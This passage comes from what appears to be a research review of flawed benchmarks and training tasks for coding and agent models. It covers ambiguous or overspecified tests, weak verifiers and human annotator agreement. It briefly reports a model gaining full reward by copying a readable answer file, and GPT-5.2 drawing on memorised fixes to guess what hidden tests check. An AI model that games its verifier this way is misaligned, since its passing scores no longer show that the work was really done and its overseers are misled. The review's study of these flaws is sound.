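| Verified | Wang and colleagues | Mismatch between issue and pull request | 13.6% |
| Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | Flawed tasks found among the 138 audited | At least 16% |
| Verified | Aggarwal and Hu | Overspecified tests | 23% |
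| Pro | Dan and colleagues | Unstated requirement or contradiction | 21% |
| Pro | OpenAI, AI-assisted review | Broken, minus weak tests | About 23% |
| Pro | OpenAI, engineers | Broken, minus weak tests | About 25% |
| Pro | Aggarwal and Hu | Overspecified tests | 35% |

Aggarwal and Hu's figures are the highest for both benchmarks, partly because their definition is strict. Their two models also couldn't look in the repository, where existing code might settle a detail the description leaves open. Wang and colleagues used a narrow definition for one of the most relevant faults, a test that demands exact text the issue never gives. They found only one case in Verified, an error message in astropy-13033, so they didn't apply the label to django-16667.

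The top 30 Verified submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Difficulty explains part of this gap, since the models flagged 13% of the tasks that engineers expected to take under 15 minutes and 58% of those expected to take over an hour. But the gap remained large among tasks of similar difficulty. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests, 61% of the failed patches they rechecked passed.

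A strict test affects training only if a model passes it on some attempts and fails it on others. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that no top submission solved, and a model in training might fail those every time. But nearly all the top submissions passed the four sound tasks that the models wrongly flagged. The tests for those four tasks required particular choices, such as a fixed list order or an exact error message, but most systems made the expected choice.

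### Open training sets

The two benchmarks have had far more human attention than most training data. For a less polished collection, Wang and colleagues had two annotators label all 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, an open set of Python tasks for training coding agents. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 on whether a task had a mismatch, and found one in 44.3% of the tasks. The most common kinds were:

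- **Scope creep (17.6%):** the pull request did more than the issue asked.
- **Unstated text or values (15.9%):** the tests demanded something exact that the issue never gave.
- **Incomplete specification (14.0%):** the maintainers had to ask for missing information, or the request changed during discussion.

These shares can't be added because one task can have several labels. The remaining labels, mostly for faulty or follow-up pull requests, cover at most 275 tasks, so at least 805 tasks, or 33%, must have one or more of the three problems above. Some of these tasks may still be graded fairly, because the annotators identified scope creep mainly from what developers had written about the pull request, and the tests may not cover the extra work. The 15.9% is a more direct measure of unfair grading because it is based on requirements in the tests themselves.

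The comparison with Verified suggests that human screening reduces this kind of fault. Unstated text or values affected 15.9% of SWE-Gym and 0.2% of Verified, while incomplete specifications affected 14.0% and 3.6%. The collections contain different projects, so screening may not explain the whole difference.

Developers of larger training sets generally screen tasks automatically. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built a reinforcement learning dataset with tasks in 20 programming languages. They started with 29.5 million pull requests and narrowed them to 41,349 runnable tasks, each with at least one test that failed before the original fix and passed after it. Three language models then judged whether each issue was clear enough to work from, and the team kept only the tasks that all three approved. This removed about 20% of the tasks, leaving 33,049.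 A final check for unstable test results reduced the total to 32,079.

It is hard to say how much ambiguity got through. The team tested various filters on OpenAI's 1,699 annotated tasks, counting an issue as unclear if any of the three engineers had marked it so. The best filter caught 40% of the unclear issues. For the final pipeline, the team chose instructions that caught only 10%, because they rarely rejected clear issues. By this standard, 83% of the issues these instructions flagged were unclear.

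The pipeline probably catches more than 10%, because it drops a task if any of its three models objects. But the team didn't test this exact combination. It did test a consensus rule with different instructions, which caught only 6%. That low figure suggests the rule flagged an issue only when all three models called it unclear.

The human labels may also make the filters look worse than they are. All three engineers objected to only about one in ten of the issues counted as unclear in this test. A filter that misses an issue that two of the three engineers found acceptable hasn't necessarily made a serious mistake.

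Suppose 38% of the 41,349 tasks were unclear by the any-engineer standard, as in SWE-bench. Even if every task the filter removed was unclear, about 23% of the remaining tasks would still be unclear. The real share could be lower or higher, because these tasks come from many more projects and languages than SWE-bench's.

The clarity filter also doesn't remove tasks just because their tests are too strict. Instead, Badertdinov and colleagues had a model label each task with likely defects, such as vague requirements or names that the tests expect but the issue omits. They then compared clean and defective tasks matched for language and size of change. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% of the clean tasks and 8% of the defective ones within three attempts. Some of the defects, such as essential information on an outside website, don't involve strict tests. The team also wrote descriptions of functions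 that the tests call, and a developer who adds these to the prompts would train on less ambiguous tasks.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) counts missing names without relying on anyone's judgement, by comparing the original fix with its tests and looking for new names, like `get_annotation`, that one defines and the other uses. It found at least one such name in 9 of 26 SWE-rebench tasks and 66 of 131 Pro tasks. These samples contained only tasks whose fixes involved new names, so the shares are higher than they would be in a random sample. Pro's added descriptions also supply many of the names.

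*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* shows how much the choice of filter matters for training data. It compares a new automated filter, which learns from past human annotations, with five other methods on 5,000 random tasks from the original SWE-rebench, using the same language model for all six. The new filter rejected 3,276 tasks (66%) as unclear or badly tested, while the others rejected between 43% and 82%. The 66% is not a measure of ambiguity, because the filter's label for bad tests can include weak ones, and the filter wrongly flagged about 21% of sound test suites in an earlier trial on Python tasks.

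Filtering seemed to improve training. A small model trained on successful solutions to the tasks that passed the new filter solved 66.2% of Verified, compared with 54.4% for one trained on solutions from the whole sample. The first model used fewer than half as many examples. Both models learned by imitation, so the result doesn't show how the rejected tasks would have affected reinforcement learning.

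### Weak tests and memorised solutions

Some of the same benchmarks have tests that are too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to Verified, partly by generating plausible but wrong patches and writing tests to catch them. According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. *SWE-ABS* examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

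Strengthening a weak test can also make it overspecified. The SWE-ABS team found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the original fix, and it had to correct those tests before counting the rejected patches.

Memorised solutions also distort the results, because they let a model pass an unfair test without guessing. The code behind these benchmarks is public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

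In one of OpenAI's examples, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior," and the model inferred what those tests might require from its memory that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1.

Aggarwal and Hu note that a model may pass a flagged task by guessing the missing detail, inferring it from the repository or recalling it from training. On a new task built from private code, the model would have to guess or infer, so pass rates on public benchmarks can make unfair tests look less harmful than they are.

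## Audits of agent training environments and of benchmarks across domains

Tasks built from real repositories start with a request that somebody made, but many other agent tasks were written mostly or entirely by a language model. Audits of these model-written collections find faults in most tasks. The most common fault is a check that accepts wrong answers, and the share of faults that comes from ambiguity is hard to determine.

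### How the parts of an environment can disagree

An agent environment combines an instruction, a sandbox (the isolated computer and its files) and a verifier, and any two of these can conflict. In one task from TMax, the open collection that Yao and colleagues filtered, the instruction is to make the web server Nginx listen on 127.0.0.1:8080. A model that wrote exactly this address in the configuration file would fail, because the verifier checks for "listen" followed directly by "8080". An instruction can also conflict with the sandbox, for example by requiring a program that isn't installed. The sandbox can also undermine the verifier. In another TMax task, the model must reproduce the text that scrolls across a video, but the correct text is in a file the model can read. One model's reconstruction was far less accurate than required, so it copied the file and earned full reward.

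Neither TMax example involves ambiguity. The Nginx instruction is clear, and the readable answer file is an exploit. A third TMax task, which comes closer to ambiguity, asks for a Rust program that keeps only spaces and the letters a to z. One model used a function called `is_ascii_alphabetic`, and its output was correct to the last byte. But the model got 0 because the verifier also searched the code for the text `is_alphabetic` and did not find it.

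A fair verifier sometimes has to check things the instruction leaves out. In their paper on *Veritas*, a system that writes verifiers automatically, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer service agent handling a refund. Company policy, rather than the task text, requires the agent to ask the customer to confirm beforehand and to report back afterwards. Checking for these steps is fair if the agent can read the policy, but an auditor who reads only the task text could mistake them for unstated requirements.

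### Three collections of terminal tasks

Yao and colleagues at Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University audited three open collections of tasks that a model completes by typing commands. Ivison, Yin and colleagues released the cleanest of the three in *Tmax* (2026), along with a method for training terminal agents. The other two are TerminalTraj and the collection described in *TermiGen* (2026), which several language model agents built by dividing up the work.

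GPT-5.4 read each task's instruction, its verifier code and the files that set up its sandbox, without running anything. It judged whether the task was unambiguous to a competent agent and whether such an agent could pass by following the instruction faithfully. It then labeled the task as clean or as having one of seven kinds of defect.

| Collection | Clean | Verifier too weak | All other defects |
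|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% | 23.8% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% | 29.5% |

Yao and colleagues also count ambiguous instructions as a defect, but their text gives percentages only for the largest categories, so we can work out only an upper limit on the ambiguous share. That limit is 23.8% in TMax, 29.5% in TerminalTraj and 18.9% in TermiGen. The TermiGen figure excludes the 19.6% of tasks judged a "mismatch", meaning that the verifier checks something the instruction doesn't imply. The true shares are probably well below these limits, which also include missing files, leaked answers, trivial tasks and miscellaneous bugs.

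Mismatches are also relevant to ambiguity, since they include tests that enforce an unstated detail. Ambiguous and mismatched tasks together make up between 19.6% and 38.5% of TermiGen, and at most 23.8% of TMax. But some mismatches, such as the one in the Nginx task, are contradictions that don't depend on how the instruction is read.

Verifiers can also reject correct work because they are wrong. Yao and colleagues describe five attempts in which a model did what the instruction asked and scored 0. In three of them, the verifier's answer was wrong. One task gave a formula whose correct result was 0.664799, but the verifier's answer was 0.664815. A model could pass only by giving a wrong answer, so this is an exploitable flaw rather than an ambiguity. Only the Rust attempt failed over a choice that the instruction had left open. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common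 each fault is.

### A second opinion on the verdicts

To test GPT-5.4's verdicts, the Salesforce team had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 120 TMax tasks, 15 with each verdict, without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. The two models agreed on only 22.5% of the tasks. Because the sample had equal numbers of each verdict, they would have agreed on 12.5% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.11.

Agreement on whether a task was clean or defective was much higher, at 83.3%. But GPT-5.4 had marked 105 of the 120 tasks as defective, so a judge that called every task defective would have agreed with it 87.5% of the time. Kappa for this two-way choice is about 0.28.

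Claude gave the same label as GPT-5.4 to 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had labeled defective, but to only 6 of the 15 it had labeled clean. If those rates held across TMax, Claude would label only about a fifth of the collection clean, compared with GPT-5.4's 35.8%. This is a rough guess because it relies on only 15 tasks that GPT-5.4 had labeled clean.

An exact ambiguity rate from this audit would therefore depend as much on the judge as on the tasks. Each task received only one verdict, so a model that found both a missing detail and a weak verifier had to choose which to report. Choosing the weak verifier can be reasonable, because it may accept solutions to both readings, and then the missing detail does not lower the reward for either. An audit would be more informative if auditors wrote a solution for each sensible reading and ran them all through the verifier.

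### Benchmarks in nine domains

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) avoided the single-label problem in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* by recording each issue separately. Their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect a task's instruction, files and grading method. They ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which they took from the release reports of recent models and from papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025.

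The auditor rates each issue by imagining five experienced developers who see only the prompt, and judging whether most of them could reliably write a solution that passes the tests. An issue is minor if most could do so with deliberate work, though some would choose a reasonable reading that fails the tests. It is major if expertise can't make up for what the prompt leaves out, or if the tests are too narrow, too broad or check the wrong thing. By this standard, 25.7% of the tasks had a major issue and another 15.1% had only minor ones.

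| Domain | Tasks | Major issue | Minor issues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |

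Neither column measures ambiguity. Major issues include other problems, such as wrong answer keys, broken sandboxes and weak tests, while a task with two sensible readings, only one of which passes, fits the description of a minor issue fairly well.

Unclear instructions were the main problem where grading is mechanical, as with a numeric answer or a multiple-choice option, accounting for 65% of the issues in mathematics and 69% in science. Most of the rest involved the grading, such as incorrect answer keys. In retrieval and safety, where grading often relies on rubrics or a language model, more than half of the issues were in the evaluation.

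These are shares of issues rather than tasks, and one task can have several issues. The audit found 490 major issues in 403 of the mathematics tasks. If 65% of those issues concerned instructions, between 8% and 10% of all the mathematics tasks had a major problem with their instructions. The same calculation for science gives 15% to 24%.

A few benchmarks strongly affect the domain figures. Five of the 22 safety benchmarks contain about 60% of the safety tasks with major issues. One of the five is *Artificial Hivemind*, which sorted WildChat queries by how open-ended they are. The audit flagged 255 of 500 tasks in this benchmark. The audit tool compares an instruction with a verifiable answer, so some of these flags may only mean that an open-ended request has no fixed answer.

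Human reviewers checked 56 of the major issues, drawn from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. For 30 minor issues, the figures were 63% and 83%.

The audit also misses issues. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran a second version on eight benchmarks, in which the auditor could also read recordings of models attempting the tasks. On average, the version without recordings caught only 53% of the major issues found by the version with them. Without recordings, the audit found major issues in 4.2% of SWE-bench Verified and only minor ones in another 7.2%, less than the 14% to 23% found by dedicated audits of that benchmark. It is hard to say whether false alarms outnumber misses overall.

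### Gaps that no test checks

A prompt can also have gaps that don't affect the grade. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found many such gaps in DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks. DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch and intended the tests to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour.

The TestJack tool checks model solutions that have already passed the official tests. It writes extra tests for behaviour that the prompt seems to require, keeps those that the official solution passes, and runs them on the models' solutions. If the prompt doesn't state a requirement and more than half of the models miss it, TestJack classifies the prompt as underspecified instead of counting the solutions as wrong. By this rule, 29 of the 113 prompts (25.7%) were underspecified. The match with the 25.7% from Auto Benchmark Audit is a coincidence.

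In one of these tasks, a program displays a log and needs a flag that indicates whether the view is following the newest entries. The prompt doesn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off, and either value makes sense. In that case, the official solution sets the flag to false because the view won't follow new entries, while all 30 solutions examined set it to true because the view is at the end of the log.

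The official tests check the flag only when the two readings agree, so none of the 30 solutions lost reward. A stricter test would have failed all 30, so it wouldn't have given a model much to learn from either. The count of 29 prompts therefore can't be used to estimate how often ambiguity changes a grade.

Such gaps could start to matter if a developer tightened the tests, and there is good reason to do so. The careful version of TestJack audits each solution individually and found that 43.5% of the accepted DeepSWE solutions violated a requirement. A version that takes less work applies tests written for one solution to all the others. It rejected 1,822 solutions, compared with 1,240 for the careful version, which also rejected only about half of those 1,822. Yao, Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts. Some of the reused tests evidently enforced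 one reading of an unclear request.

TestJack's rule can err in both directions. Models may understand an unstated requirement and still skip it because untested work earns no reward, which would make clear prompts look ambiguous. The rule also assumes that the official tests never check for more than the prompt requires, so it can't detect overspecified tests.

### Why filtered collections look cleaner

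The lowest figures come from a heavily filtered collection. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) used language models to write training tasks for agents that search the web and write up what they find. They kept 5,934 of 17,000 tasks with checkable requirements (35%) and 2,227 of 3,000 open-ended tasks (74%). Human annotators then inspected 100 tasks of each type from the final data.

Of the 100 open-ended tasks sampled, 98 passed a check that the task was clear and suited to a long answer backed by evidence. Among the checkable tasks, annotators found one question that left out a constraint its rubric enforced and two grading programs that added constraints missing from the rubric. About 1% to 3% of the tasks therefore had such faults, though with a sample of 100, the true rate of unclear open-ended tasks could be as high as 7%.

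The results differ from TMax's partly because the reviewers checked for different things. Xie and colleagues had annotators check whether an open-ended task was clear, which is an easier standard to meet than requiring every good answer to score equally well. Their grader compares each report's instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight with those of a reference report, so equally accurate reports can get different scores.

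The filters may also let ambiguous tasks through. The audited QUEST tasks all came with a successful example solution, which the team used for imitation training. When a model failed a checkable task, it tried again with the detailed grading results as a hint. The model could then satisfy a constraint that the question never mentioned, and the task would stay in the collection.

The Salesforce filter can also let ambiguous tasks through. In its last step, Yao and colleagues kept the tasks that GPT-5.4 solved at least once in two tries. Suppose a task has two readings and its verifier accepts only one. If the model picks a reading at random on each try, the task has a 75% chance of being kept. Reward on such tasks varies between attempts, so training on them can teach a model to choose the reading the verifier accepts.

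Still, curation probably explains a good part of the difference, because the difference also appears when the auditor and the definitions stay the same. Auto Benchmark Audit found no major issues in 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found them in only 6 of 500 tasks from MathArena. It found major issues in 118 of 200 questions from natural_reasoning, a collection of more than a million. In coding, the rate was 35% for SWE-bench-Live and 4.2% for the human-screened SWE-bench Verified. The subject matter differs too, and a competition problem may be easier to state completely than a question about the real world.

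Cleaner tasks also seem to train better models. With the same starting models and nearly the same training method, the filtered TMax tasks produced average gains 106% larger than the full collection did on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. Yao and colleagues removed weak verifiers, unclear instructions and very hard tasks together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing ambiguity.

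A developer who screens verifiers mainly for leniency could also be left with ones that err mostly by being too strict. When Zhang and colleagues had language models write verifiers, the finished ones erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, whereas the Salesforce audit found mostly verifiers that were too lenient. The studies tested for leniency differently, however. The Salesforce auditor considered whether any plausible fake could pass. Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers on a limited set of wrong attempts, after giving the model a chance to rewrite any verifier that accepted an obviously wrong one, such as the untouched starting files.

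Even a low rate of unclear tasks can affect many training attempts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100 million attempts during reinforcement learning. If 2% of the tasks in a run of that size were unclear, and every task got the same number of attempts, about two million attempts would be affected.

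## How often human graders agree with each other and with themselves

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask people to judge it. Two annotators who compare the same pair of chatbot answers usually pick the same one between 60% and 75% of the time. They disagree partly because their tastes differ and partly because they make mistakes. Researchers can start to separate these causes by asking the same person to judge the same pair again, but few have done so. In one small study, people contradicted their own earlier choices about as often as different annotators disagree with each other.

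### Published agreement figures

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early preference dataset in which hired labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Most pairs got a single label, but 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement. Ouyang and colleagues later found almost the same agreement rate among the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data. They also hired a second group without a screening test, whose members agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3% of the time.

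*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early assistant, reports about 63% agreement between crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers, not among the crowd workers themselves. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new annotators relabelled some of Anthropic's data, and their choices matched the original labels 59% of the time. Agreement among the new annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.25. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend it when different annotators see different items.

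Some later projects collected several labels for every item. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, had four graduates judge each pair, while *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, used students. People rated single answers for Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (2024). In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators chose the better of two answers and said how much better it was. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports agreement on both choices and grades.

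Two other teams wanted to record how much people's opinions differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended queries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released the Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, who chose among four answers at a time.

| Source | Year | Annotators | Labels per item | Measure | Value |
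|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Trained labellers | Usually 1 | Agreement rate | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Screened contractors | 2 or more where measured | Agreement rate | 72.6% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Crowd workers, compared with researchers | 1 | Agreement rate | About 63% |
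| *HREF* | 2024 | Graduates recruited online | 4 | Each annotator against the others | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | 2024 | Students | 2 or more where measured | Agreement rate | 70% on helpfulness, 86% on harmlessness |
| *HelpSteer2* | 2024 | About 1,000 people | Up to 5 | Weighted kappa, helpfulness | 0.465 before review, 0.706 after |
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | 2025 | Study participants | 2 or more where measured | Alpha | 0.25 |
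| Wang, Zeng and colleagues | 2025 | Over 6,400 people, many of them specialists | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2025 | Independent annotators | 25 | Entropy | Mostly high |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | 2025 | 3,603 paid annotators | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Individual choices | No single figure |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | 2026 | Panels | 2 or more | Agreement rate; kappa | 72.1%; 0.421 |

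Entropy measures how widely the labels spread. It is zero if all 25 people choose the same label and highest if they divide evenly among the options.

### Why the figures can't be compared directly

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the datasets, partly because agreement depends heavily on how similar the answers are. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when a person had written one of them. A team can therefore raise its agreement rate by choosing easier pairs.

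The way ties are counted affects the agreement rate even more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the other 46% of comparisons, one chose a winner and the other called a tie. The agreement rate is therefore 44% if a tie counts as a separate verdict, and 90% if only opposite winners count as disagreement. When the summarisation team measured agreement with researchers, it left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. Wang, Zeng and colleagues offered no tie option, so their annotators had to pick a winner even when the answers seemed equally good.

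The highest value in the table, 0.890, also comes after a lot of cleaning. For each pair of answers, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three were still too far apart. Suppose five annotators give scores of +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, where a positive score favours the second answer. Only four of the ten pairs of annotators prefer the same answer. Once the two negative scores are removed, the remaining three annotators all prefer the second answer. In *HelpSteer2*, quality checks by the company that supplied the labels raised kappa from 0.465 to 0.706, which suggests that review can raise a published figure substantially.

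Both Nvidia figures also use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small differences in score less than large ones. On the HelpSteer3 scale, which runs from −3 to +3, two annotators who give +1 and −1 prefer different answers, as do two who give +3 and −3, but the penalty for the first pair is at most a ninth of the penalty for the second.

Different coefficients can give very different values for agreement on the same labels. Annotators for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* judged an answer complete only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for this judgement was 0.411, while a coefficient that depends less on how common each label is gave 0.846.

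Agreement also depends on what graders are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged these separately. To give a single preference, each worker has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and workers may do this differently.

Training and management have less predictable effects. The summarisation team kept only labellers who agreed with its researchers often enough, so its 72% figure partly reflects how well the labellers learned the researchers' standards. Of the two companies that supplied HelpSteer3's annotators, one had annotators who mostly called an answer "better", while the other's more often gave scores near the middle. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators to be more or less decisive, though the two groups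 also had different prompts.

### Experts grading professional work

Experts don't clearly agree with each other more often than chat annotators do. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations, had experienced professionals compare a model's work with another professional's. They spent an average of 109 minutes reviewing a model's work the first time they graded a task. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader matched their judgments 66% of the time.

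OpenAI then asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5's work that had lost to the human version. In 23% of the new ratings, the expert preferred the model's work. In about 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic, and in the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, acceptable but weaker. Many of these comparisons were therefore between two usable pieces of work. A grader's taste can more easily decide such comparisons, although the model's version may have lacked some helpful detail.

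In HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, physicians judged whether a model's reply met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 29,511 such cases with 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5%. This is less disagreement than in the chat figures, but the physicians said yes 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, and kappa is only about 0.36. They disagreed most, in 30.0% of cases, on criteria about seeking more context, which test how well a reply handles missing information.

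A detailed rubric can make graders agree much more closely, at least on total scores. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the scores of graders who shared a rubric had a correlation of 0.986. Graders who disagreed with the lead expert usually did so over whether a financial model was easy to verify and maintain, which is closer to taste, and rarely over the numbers. The correlation may overstate agreement, because two graders whose scores always differed by ten points would still have a correlation of 1.

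At the other extreme, two experts in *MedSkillAudit* (2026) scored 75 add-on skills for medical research agents without first agreeing on reference points. They put only 28 of the skills (37%) in the same rank, and their scores differed by an average of 13.8 points. The tasks in the two studies differ so much that the rubric can't explain the whole gap. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal writing, found that few benchmarks report how well their human graders agree with each other.

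### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a repeat test that is close to ordinary preference labelling. Participants compared two chatbot answers to each of their own past queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

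If everyone has a stable favourite in each pair but picks it only 80% of the time, a person would repeat the same choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical favourites would agree equally often. Inconsistency of this size could account for nearly all the disagreement in a dataset with an agreement rate of about 70%, even if the graders' tastes didn't differ.

The evidence is too limited to conclude that it does. With 75 pairs and ten people, the margin of error is at least ten percentage points either way. Some of the 24 changed answers may have shifted to "about the same" rather than reversed. The participants were also judging how an assistant used their personal information, and they may be more or less consistent about that than about ordinary chat answers.

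In the summarisation project, taking the most common of three labels, instead of one label, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if some individual labels were mistakes. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, up from 65–80%. Discussion can bring out an error that one person missed, but it can also lead people to defer to a colleague, so the rise may not be due only to corrected errors.

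Studies that had people repeat their ratings on related tasks also found moderate consistency. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and again later with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated the same images six months apart, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Neither study asked people to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

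### Whether the recorded preferences are real

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels don't record a preference. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They apply this to two datasets that use scores out of 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were.

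In PRISM, the team found 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (19.9%), but for the median annotator the share was 56.4%. The overall share may be much lower because annotators with many pairs were more consistent than the rest.

The PluriHarms test used three pairs of prompts, each pair expressing the same request in different words. In 281 comparisons, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded version. The paper also reports a higher overall inconsistency rate of 35.7% for PluriHarms, but some of those differences were justified because the rate includes pairs in which one prompt was more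 harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given different scores to exactly the same reply:

| Category | What happened | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no real opinion | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed an opinion on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
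| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled | The annotator had a real but wavering view | A reply about the character of people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

These cases don't show how often people are inconsistent, because the team selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. The paper also uses the content of a reply to tell a non-attitude from a constructed preference, so its finding that inconsistent scores for generic greetings were all non-attitudes follows partly from its definitions. PRISM participants saw several replies to a prompt together, and a greeting might get a lower score beside a better reply.

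Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such noise skews scores in one direction, so it doesn't average out over many labels. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will automatically look consistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores. The team also leaves open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

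These rates are hard to apply to preference pairs, because a person whose score for an answer falls from 87 to 54 may still prefer it to the alternative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with contested or value-laden judgements.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue for keeping disagreement in the data. They distinguish annotation errors, such as a misread instruction, from human label variation, legitimate differences in how people judge. One annotator may care most about accuracy and another about brevity, and a single combined label hides this. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that attributed fewer than a quarter of disagreements to pure error. They want developers to release each annotator's labels and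 stop discarding contested items.

The two positions are compatible because annotators can disagree with each other while each stays consistent. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any repeat test while disagreeing with one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Kraus and Kroll suggest treating disagreement differently depending on the task. If annotators are counting words, a disagreement means someone made a mistake. If they are deciding whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, and the spread of answers is worth keeping. Chat preferences can involve both kinds of judgement, since an annotator may check a fact and react to the tone in the same comparison.

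### Preferences that depend on working conditions

Annotators could also drift in the same direction because they share the same working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to test for this. They use "rater state" to mean things like mood and attention during the work, and write the preference that a reward model learns as an average over states:

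p̄(y ≻ y′ | x) = E_s[σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))]

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, s is the annotator's state, r is how good an answer seems in that state, and σ converts the difference into a probability.

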